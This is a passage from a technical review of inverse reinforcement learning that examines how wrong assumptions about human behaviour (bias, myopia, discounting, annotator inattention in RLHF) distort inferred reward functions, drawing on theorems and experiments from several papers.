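U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁)

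The outer inequalities hold because each robot is the best response to the kind of person it assumes, and the middle one follows from the definition of H₁. Therefore, wrongly assuming that a person is literal is never worse than wrongly assuming that a person is pedagogic.

They checked this on demonstrations from 60 people, who crossed a grid with three colours of tile. Each colour was either safe or took away 2 points, so the robot had to guess which of eight possible reward functions was right. Some participants earned points only for their own route. Others knew that a learner would watch them and that they would also earn whatever the learner earned. As the proof predicts, R₁ did significantly worse with literal people than R₀ did with people who were teaching. But R₁ also did slightly, though not significantly, worse than R₀ with the people who were teaching. One reason is that the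 literal model described 30% of these people better than the pedagogic model did. In simulations, however, such a mixture only lowered R₁'s accuracy to 90%, which is too little to explain the result.

The pedagogic model predicted the teachers' actions better than the literal model did. A blend of the two predicted them better still, but giving R₁ this blend did not improve its guesses. Milli and Dragan explain with a small example how a human model can predict better and yet infer worse. A person has goal A or goal B and takes one of three routes. In nine demonstrations, the counts are:

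| | Route 1 | Route 2 | Route 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal A | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Goal B | 0 | 2 | 4 |

One human model has these proportions right. Another has them right for goal A but swaps routes 2 and 3 for goal B, so it predicts route 2 two-thirds of the time for that goal. The accurate model gives the nine observed routes a probability four times as high, but inference depends only on how much likelier a route is under one goal than under the other. Routes 1 and 3 identify the goal in both models, so underestimating route 3 doesn't make the inaccurate model's inferences worse. For route 2, starting from even odds, the accurate model gives each goal 50%, while the inaccurate one gives goal B 67%. Goal B is the true goal in two-thirds of the route 2 demonstrations. Over all nine demonstrations, the accurate model gives the true goals a joint probability of 12.5%, and the inaccurate model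 gives them 14.8%.

The inaccurate model infers the goal better here because its error happens to offset an error in the prior, which treated the two goals as equally likely even though goal B was twice as common as goal A. With the correct prior, the accurate model would infer better. The example therefore shows that this reversal can happen, not that it usually does. But nobody knows the correct prior over human reward functions, so choosing the human model with the best predictions does not guarantee the best inferred rewards.

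### Biases that reveal more than optimal behaviour

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that a person with a known bias can reveal more about her reward function than an optimal person can, which is a reason to model biases in detail. In one of their simulations, a person crosses an icy grid with a hole in it and two prizes. The larger prize is worth 4, and the robot has to infer whether the smaller one is worth 1 or nothing. An optimal person detours round the hole to the larger prize in either case, so the robot cannot infer the smaller prize's value from her route. A myopic person who looks only five steps ahead goes for the smaller prize if it is worth something, so a robot that knows how far ahead she looks can infer the prize's value from her route.

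In a driving simulation, the robot watched a driver to infer which of four reward functions she had. When the driver planned seven steps ahead, she merged in much the same way under all four, so the robot learned almost nothing. When she planned three steps ahead, she went off the road to overtake if she cared enough about speed, and her behaviour removed about half of the robot's uncertainty.

This advantage depends on knowing the bias. When the robot treated biased people as Boltzmann-rational, it could do worse than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its prior. A model with the right type of bias at the wrong strength often avoided this, and in two tests even a model with the wrong form of myopia did. These results are more encouraging than the essays of 2017, but each simulated person had a single bias that the researchers had specified themselves.

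Later work has added limits on attention and foresight. In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) simulated a driver who tends to overlook ice and plans well, but only for the objects she has noticed. The researchers gave a standard IRL method her true reward function and let it fit extra rewards for driving on ice, as well as her noise and discount factor. It still could not reproduce her driving. She crossed two icy patches about equally often, while the fitted driver crossed the first, largely avoided the second and sometimes never reached the goal. Rewards for ice could not explain her behavior because she was neither seeking ice nor avoiding it.

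Banerjee and colleagues then recovered the attentional biases of 215 simulated drivers in scenes from real traffic, using about 12 minutes of driving for each. Their method requires the reward function as an input, so it solves the reverse of the IRL problem. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (2026) infers a reward function for people who plan further ahead in some states than in others. It assumes that a person's reward function is the same however far ahead she plans. This seems to be a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann asked for, since a separate reward function for each planning depth would allow far more explanations of the same behaviour.

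People also choose badly while they are still learning what they like, as when a viewer tries several genres before settling on thrillers. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) asked what an observer can infer from her choices. Suppose she is a *no-regret* learner, meaning that her average shortfall from always making the best choice shrinks to zero. The observer can then find her favourite genre by guessing that it is whatever she chose last. It cannot in general learn how much she values the other genres, however long it watches, because she may settle on thrillers in the same way whether comedies are nearly as good or dreadful. If her choices instead converge to the Boltzmann rule, she keeps choosing every genre at a rate that depends on its value. These departures from optimal behaviour are informative, as in the driving simulation,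 and the observer can work out the rewards from the frequencies if it knows β and the sum of the rewards.

### Keeping several reward functions in play

A learner can also avoid settling on one reward function. Suppose someone says she wants avocado toast but nearly always eats cake. Her words and her behaviour suggest different reward functions, so at least one of the models used to interpret them must be wrong. Bayes' rule multiplies the two likelihoods, but every candidate reward function makes one of the sources very improbable, and normalising the tiny products can give a meaningless posterior.

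*Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) introduces Multitask Inverse Reward Design (MIRD), which combines reward functions from two sources by mixing the behaviours they produce. MIRD simulates an agent that pursues one source's reward function in a random share of trials and the other's in the rest. It then uses IRL to find a single reward function that would explain the mixture. Repeating this with different shares produces a range of reward functions. The paper proves that acting on any of these earns at least as much true reward as acting on the worse of the two sources.

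One test of MIRD used a simulated kitchen and an agent that avoids destroying options it may need later. One source gave cake 3 points, the other gave toast 3 points, and both gave pasta 1 point. With MIRD, the agent turned the flour into dough, which is useful for cake and toast but makes pasta impossible. That would be a mistake if both 3-point scores were too high and the person wanted pasta. A more cautious variant lets the value of each dish come from either source, so it includes the possibility that only pasta matters. With this variant, the agent left the flour alone, which kept every dish possible but made none of them. In another test, both versions occasionally did nothing when making dough would have been safe.

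In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) drop the Boltzmann rule. For each demonstrator, the designer declares a limit ε on how far the behaviour falls short of optimal. The learner keeps the set of all reward functions under which every demonstrator is within their limit. If the limits are correct, this set always contains the true reward function, and adding demonstrators can only shrink it. The researchers tested the method on a grid with 20 portals, where each demonstrator knew how to use just one. They measured how far the truly optimal policy fell short under the inferred reward function, with 0 being a perfect score. The shortfall was 0.389 with one demonstrator and 0.043 with 20. A standard method based on noisy rationality hardly improved, from 0.564 to 0.550, because it fitted the reward to what these poor demonstrators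 did.

The declared limits now play the role of the human model, though. A limit that is too tight can exclude the true reward function, while a loose one excludes very little. A reward function that scores everything equally satisfies any limit, since no behaviour falls short under it. Kim and colleagues therefore choose the reward function in the set that most favours the demonstrators over a policy known to be poor. For Bob the smoker, someone would first have to declare how far his smoking falls short of what he values, which is most of what the learner was supposed to infer.

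### Human models in the training of language models

Developers of language models make similar assumptions in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). An annotator sees two answers to a prompt and picks one, and a reward function learned from many such choices guides the model's training. The usual human model is the Bradley–Terry model, which *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) defines as

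P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(y₁) − r(y₂))))

This is the Boltzmann rule with two options and β = 1. It is well-specified if some reward function r gives the actual probabilities. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) describes two ways people violate it. They may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and different annotators may want different things, which pairwise choices cannot separate. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) questions the more basic assumption that annotators always have a preference for the task to capture.

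Inattention can even reverse the inferred ranking, according to *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026). In its model, inattention shrinks the effect of a difference in reward but not the effect of the annotator's default habits. Suppose an annotator would, on reflection, give a correct answer a reward 1 higher than a longer, wrong one. If she gives the comparison a fifth of her full attention and has a default pull of 0.5 towards length, the log odds of her choosing the correct answer are 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3, so she picks the wrong answer 57% of the time. The fitted reward function then ranks the wrong answer higher, and more labels of the same kind make this mistake look more certain.

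Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, proved that some biases cannot be detected from any number of observed choices. In their model, a user repeatedly chooses among options with unknown success rates and learns from the results. Suppose she mistakes half of her failures for successes. An option that works 20% of the time then seems to her to work 60% of the time (0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8), and one that works 80% of the time seems to work 90%. Her choices have exactly the same probabilities as those of an unbiased user whose options really work 60% and 90% of the time. An observer who sees only the choices can therefore only guess which user is which. In simulations with up to 800 choices per user, classifiers were right 50% of the time. The proof assumes that the observer cannot see whether each choice succeeds, since that information would make it possible to tell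 the two users apart.

An observer can expose some biases by intervening. A user with *confirmation bias* explains away the failures of an option she already trusts, so if the observer makes that option fail repeatedly, she keeps choosing it after an unbiased user would have given up. In simulations, 16 consecutive forced failures were enough to separate the two kinds of user almost completely. A gentler version, which waited for users to choose the option themselves, took 27 rounds but caused unbiased users only about 10 failures. Biechy and colleagues proved that this test does not work on a user who overlooks a fixed share of her successes. They left open whether any intervention would expose a user who mistakes half of her failures for successes.

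They do not recommend the test for real products, where 16 failures in a row would drive people away, and they would prohibit fabricated outcomes altogether. Instead, they suggest low-stakes studies in which participants consent and see counter-evidence they can verify.

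## How much error in the human model can reward inference tolerate? (2022–2026)

No human model will ever be exactly right, so the prospects of IRL for learning values depend on how much a slightly wrong model distorts the inferred reward. If small errors in the model cause only small errors in the reward, better psychology will lead to better inferences. If a small error can ruin the result, a designer cannot know when the model is good enough. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved one theorem in support of each possibility.

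A list of numbers θ, such as the value of reaching a goal, describes the reward function and is inferred by maximum likelihood. The error in the reward is the squared distance between the inferred and the true θ. The error in the human model is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's real policy and the assumed one.

The negative theorem concerns tasks with continuous actions. For any assumed model, any data set and any tolerance, however small, there is a possible person whose policy stays within that tolerance of the model in every state and for every reward function. Each observed action is the most likely one for that person, yet the squared error in θ is more than half of the largest error the parameter range allows.

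Suppose a driver can press the accelerator by any amount from 0 to 1, and the robot has seen her press it fully. The robot's model implies that she loves speed. In fact she hates speed but wildly overvalues a narrow range of settings around the one the robot saw. If the range is narrow enough, she almost never uses it, so her policy remains almost identical to the model's. Hong and colleagues consider such cases unlikely in practice, because the overvalued settings have to match the observed data exactly.

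### When small errors stay small

The positive theorem requires both policies to be *strongly log-concave* in θ. Pick any action and plot the logarithm of its probability as a reward parameter rises. The curve may climb and then fall, but it may not climb again after falling. Someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla, for instance, does not switch to vanilla because chocolate gets better. "Strongly" means that the curve bends by at least some amount c everywhere, so it has no straight stretches. The theorem then states that

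E‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) × E[ KL(π* ‖ π̃) ]

Here θ̃ is the inferred parameter and θ* is the true one. The person's policy at θ* is π*, and the assumed policy at θ* is π̃. The left side is an average over data sets, and the right side is an average over the states the person visits.

With unlimited data, the average log-likelihood under the assumed model peaks at θ̃. Because its downward curvature is at least c, its value at θ̃ is at least (c/2)‖θ̃ − θ*‖² higher than at θ*. This difference cannot exceed the divergence at θ*, because no model predicts a person's actions better on average than her own policy does.

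The strength of this guarantee depends on c. Suppose someone chooses between two options by the Boltzmann rule with β = 1, and θ is the difference in value between them. If θ must lie between −2 and 2, c is about 0.105, and a divergence of 0.01 limits the error in θ to 0.44. If θ can lie anywhere between −5 and 5, the limit rises to 1.7, because people with strong preferences choose almost identically whether the difference is 4 or 5. If behaviour does not depend on θ at all, c is zero and there is no limit on the error. This was true of the optimal walker in Chan and colleagues' icy grid, who took the same detour whatever the smaller prize was worth.

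Log-concavity can also fail in simple tasks. Hong and colleagues give a 3 × 3 grid in which going up is the best move if θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

They also proved that the divergence is at most proportional to the error in the discount factor or the transition function. The constants are large, however. With five actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.90 and 0.91, the upper bound on the divergence is 11, which is very loose. Hong and colleagues conclude that refining a human model will steadily improve the inferred reward, but their theorem shows only that refinement lowers an upper bound on the error. A model that predicts better can still lead to a worse inferred reward, as in Milli and Dragan's example with three routes.

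### Grids, a moon lander and ten people

Hong and colleagues then tested more natural biases. In three grids of 8 × 4 squares, a simulated person could walk past lava to a goal worth 3 or stop at a nearer waypoint worth 1. She slipped in an unintended direction 30% of the time. The learner inferred only the goal's value and assumed that she was noisily optimal. She actually either underestimated how often she slipped, which drew her to the goal, or was myopic, which drew her to the waypoint. Stronger biases increased both the divergence and the reward error, but the error grew less than proportionally, and small divergences came with small errors.

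The researchers found the same pattern in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft on a pad. The unknown quantity was the pad's horizontal position. The simulated pilots misjudged their thrusters or had not finished learning to fly.

For the last test, ten people played a version with simpler controls. They tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a policy to imitate the ten players' pooled flights and treated it as the true human policy. They then gave the learner human models that mixed this policy with a near-optimal one in different proportions. The learner inferred the pad's position more accurately when the model contained more of the human policy, and no small error in the model caused a large error in the inferred reward.

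This result is encouraging, but the test was easy. Every model in the series blended the correct one with a single fixed error, whereas a psychologist improving a theory has no correct model to blend in. The learner also had to infer only one number. Hong and colleagues give no bound on the harm from optimizing an inferred reward function in a new environment, because some environments greatly magnify small differences between reward functions.

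### What the Boltzmann model tolerates

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked which errors in a human model do no harm. Let f be the assumed human model and g the rule the person actually follows, each of which maps a reward function to a policy. With unlimited data, the learner observes the policy g(R*), where R* is the true reward function, and returns a reward function R_h such that f(R_h) = g(R*). The model f is *robust to misspecification* with g if every such R_h is equivalent to R*. The definition also requires that f differ from g, that f lead to a reward function equivalent to the true one when the person does follow f, and that f be able to produce every policy that g can. Two reward functions can be called equivalent if they have the same optimal policies or, more strictly, if they rank all policies in the same order.

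The Boltzmann model preserves the full ranking only if the mistake is in β. If a person has β = 3 and the learner assumes β = 1, the learner infers rewards three times as large as hers, which doesn't change how any options compare.

A learner that assumes Boltzmann-rational choice can still infer the correct optimal policies under a wide range of mistakes about how the person chooses. The person may follow any rule that gives every action some chance and makes the best actions the most likely. Suppose three routes are worth 10, 9 and 0, and a driver takes the best one 80% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. A Boltzmann learner with β = 1 infers that the other two are equally good, each worth 2.1 less than the best. It correctly identifies the best route but misses that the second is nearly as good. A model that assumes perfect optimality, by contrast, tolerates no misspecification.

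The Boltzmann model is robust to noise of an unexpected shape but not to systematic bias, because a biased person's most likely action is often not the best one. Alice, for example, waits on the first day, even though writing her paper then would be best.

Skalse and Abate also found that the Boltzmann model, like almost every other sensible human model, does not tolerate a wrong discount factor or transition function. At the time, they presumed that a nearly correct one would still lead to nearly correct policies. Checking this required a way to measure how far apart two reward functions are.

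### Distance between reward functions

Euclidean distance, which Hong and colleagues used, is a poor measure of how much the preferences encoded by two reward functions differ. Multiplying every reward by 100 produces a distant reward function with the same preferences, while a tiny reward for tea and a tiny penalty for tea are close together but encode opposite preferences. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) uses STARC distance instead. STARC removes everything from each reward function that cannot affect the ranking of policies, scales what remains to length 1, and takes half the Euclidean distance between the results. The distance is 0 if two reward functions rank all policies alike, 1 if they rank them in opposite orders, and about 0.5 if they are unrelated. A small STARC distance limits how much an agent can lose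 by pursuing the wrong reward function, as a share of the difference between the best and worst policies.

By this measure, no *continuous* human model is safe against small perturbations. A model is continuous if slightly different rewards always produce slightly different policies, as in the Boltzmann model. Suppose someone values tea 0.01 more than coffee. With β = 1, she picks tea 50.25% of the time, but would pick it 49.75% of the time if she valued coffee 0.01 more. An error of half a percentage point in her policy can therefore reverse the inferred preference, which puts the inferred reward at a STARC distance of 1 from the true one.

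Setting a minimum size for reward functions doesn't exclude such faint preferences, because adding 100 to the value of both drinks makes the reward function large and leaves the preference as faint as before. Skalse and Abate proved that, for this reason, no continuous model can guarantee a distance below 1, however small the perturbation. The result is less alarming than it sounds, since someone with such a faint preference loses little when an assistant gets it wrong. Errors in the discount factor can do more damage.

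### A discount factor of 0.90 instead of 0.91

Much of what behaviour cannot reveal about a reward function comes from *potential shaping*. Give every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and change the reward for moving from s to s′ as follows:

R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Potential shaping gives each state a potential, which sets a bonus for entering the state and a penalty for leaving it. The two cancel after discounting, so every policy keeps its rank and a Boltzmann-rational person behaves exactly as before. Adding a constant to every reward is the special case in which all states have the same potential.

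The shaping terms cancel only with the right discount factor. Suppose a driver's true discount factor is 0.91, but the learner assumes 0.90. Give a service station a potential of 1,000 and every other state a potential of 0, and suppose that drivers always leave the station at the next step. Entering the station adds 0.90 × 1,000 = 900 to the reward. Leaving adds −1,000 one step later, which the learner discounts to −900, so it cannot distinguish a reward function with this shaping term from one without it. At the true discount factor, the later penalty is worth −910, so each visit adds a net −10. If a stop is worth 5 to the driver, an assistant that plans with the shaped reward function and the correct discount factor will avoid service stations. Estimating the discount factor more precisely does not remove the problem, because with an error of 0.0001, a potential of 100,000 has the same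 effect.

Planning with a discount factor of 0.90 as well does not restore the guarantee. Some pairs of true reward functions lead to identical behaviour at 0.91 but rank policies very differently at 0.90. Because the learner observes the same behaviour for both, the reward it infers will be far from at least one of them. Skalse and Abate proved that with any error in the discount factor, the distance between the inferred and true rewards cannot be guaranteed to stay below 0.5. The proof assumes only that potential shaping does not change the behaviour the human model predicts and that actions affect what happens next.

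An error in the transition function has the same effect. Suppose a learner believes that the ground is slippery, so a step to the right lands straight right, diagonally up or diagonally down with equal probability. One reward function gives 1 for each of these moves. Another gives −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal, which also averages 1. Both reverse the signs for moves to the left, so the learner cannot tell them apart. If the ground is actually firm, every step goes straight, so a walker goes right under the first reward function and left under the second. The guarantee fails even if the believed and true transition functions differ for only one action in one state.

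### The gym membership

A hyperbolic discounter's rewards are hard to infer even when the learner knows exactly how she discounts. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, also by Skalse and Abate, gives the example of someone deciding whether to join a gym. Joining has a reward of −1, exercising −16, and the benefits that follow 30. If she discounts as Alice does, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 to her, so she joins. Once she is at the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so she goes home. A *naïve* discounter behaves this way because she does not foresee her change of mind. A *sophisticated* one foresees it and never joins, and a *resolute* one joins and sticks to the plan.

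A second naïve discounter gets a reward of 1 from joining, −1 from exercising and nothing afterwards. She values joining at 1 and exercising at −1, as the first person does, so the two behave identically even if both choose noisily by the Boltzmann rule. But with exponential discounting at 0.9, the first person should exercise and the second should not. An assistant meant to help people overcome their impatience could not tell from their behavior which of them to encourage.

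Skalse and Abate proved that this ambiguity exists for every reward function in almost any task of bounded length, unless the exponential discount factor matches the hyperbolic discounting of the first step (0.5 in this example). This is a failure of identifiability, because the human model is correct throughout. They left the case of a misspecified hyperbolic discounter to future work.

### Why both groups can be right

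Hong and colleagues found that a small error in the discount factor has a limited effect, while Skalse and Abate found that it can have a very large effect. The results do not conflict, because they rest on different assumptions. Hong and colleagues assume that the data determine a unique θ, which excludes pairs like the shaped and unshaped reward functions for the service station. In their grids, the learner could vary only the value of the goal, so it could not represent a shaping term. Skalse and Abate let the reward for every transition take any value.

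Hong and colleagues also measure error differently from Skalse and Abate. They use Euclidean distance, under which a reward of 0.01 for tea and a penalty of 0.01 are only 0.02 apart, while Skalse and Abate use STARC, under which the two are as far apart as possible. Hong and colleagues also average over data sets and over the states a person visits, whereas Skalse and Abate's guarantees fail if a single pair of reward functions violates them.

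Skalse and Abate criticise the earlier work on most of these points. They object that real problems rarely have a unique best-fitting reward function, that Euclidean distance does not show whether a reward function is safe to optimise, and that strong log-concavity is a "rather opaque" condition that nobody has shown to be typical. These criticisms seem fair, though Hong and colleagues had already called their uniqueness assumption strong and warned that anyone relying on the bound where log-concavity fails could unknowingly make catastrophically bad inferences.

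Skalse and Abate acknowledge that a human model can fail their test even if it works for most reward functions, so large errors may be improbable when the true reward function comes from a known distribution. They also note that a less demanding distance might allow weaker guarantees. Restricting the set of reward functions could also remove the harmful pairs, as long as the true reward function stays in the set. For example, if only one transition carries any reward, the discount factor no longer affects which policies are optimal.

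In practice, a learner that favours small or simple reward functions would not give a service station a potential of 1,000 for no reason. That makes the worst case less likely, but the learner is then relying on the designer's assumptions about rewards where the data are inconclusive, and those assumptions can be misspecified too.

### Choosing where to watch

Another way to remove the ambiguity is to watch the same person in several environments. If two reward functions explain the person's behavior on slippery ground equally well, the learner can distinguish them by also watching the person walk on firm ground, provided it knows which ground is which. Earlier researchers had shown that two sufficiently different environments can be enough. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut et al., 2026) examines how to choose the environments when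 an expert's time is limited.

Their algorithm first cycles through the available environments, then repeatedly picks the one that would add the most information about parts of the reward function that are still uncertain. They proved that the worst shortfall across these environments shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of demonstrations, at a rate that does not depend on how many environments there are. In a test with 100 random mazes, a version without the initial cycle needed 20 demonstrations to do as well as simple cycling did with 100. It often picked mazes in which the expert could not reach any goal. These mazes are informative because an expert who wanders through one at random reveals that the ordinary squares are all worth the same.

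Environments outside the available set have a further error, because some aspects of the reward function cannot be learned from any of the available environments. After 100 demonstrations in a varied set, the worst shortfall across 1,000 unseen environments was 0.126 with this version, 0.196 with simple cycling and 0.244 with a single environment.

Predicting behaviour in a new setting can be impossible even when the rewards are known. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, describe a medical AI that chooses between two treatments and correctly predicts the effects of both. Observers who have seen its choices and the results want to predict what it would choose for patients whose blood pressure a second drug holds fixed. They can conclude only that the advantage it would see in one treatment over the other lies between −0.4 and 0.8, on a scale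 from −1 to 1, so it might prefer either.

Villin and colleagues' main results assume that the expert follows the human model exactly. In an appendix, they consider an expert who behaves as if pursuing a slightly different reward function, the same one in every environment. The inferred reward function then carries over about as well as the expert's own behaviour does, and "no amount of demonstrations removes this bias". If the expert differs from the model only in how randomly they act, the bound on the bias grows with the square of the proportional error, so the bound for a 20% error is four times that for a 10% error. Skalse and Abate found a wrong β harmless because it leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, but Villin and colleagues' score also depends on how random the resulting policy is.

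Where the problem is ambiguity, these results support Steinhardt's proposal to judge a hidden variable across many settings. Varied settings can also expose a human error that takes a different form in each, because no single reward function will then fit everything the person does. This would show that the learner's model is wrong, but not how to correct it. Varied settings can't expose an error that looks the same everywhere, as with Bob the smoker, and watching him in more environments would only make the learner more confident in the wrong answer.
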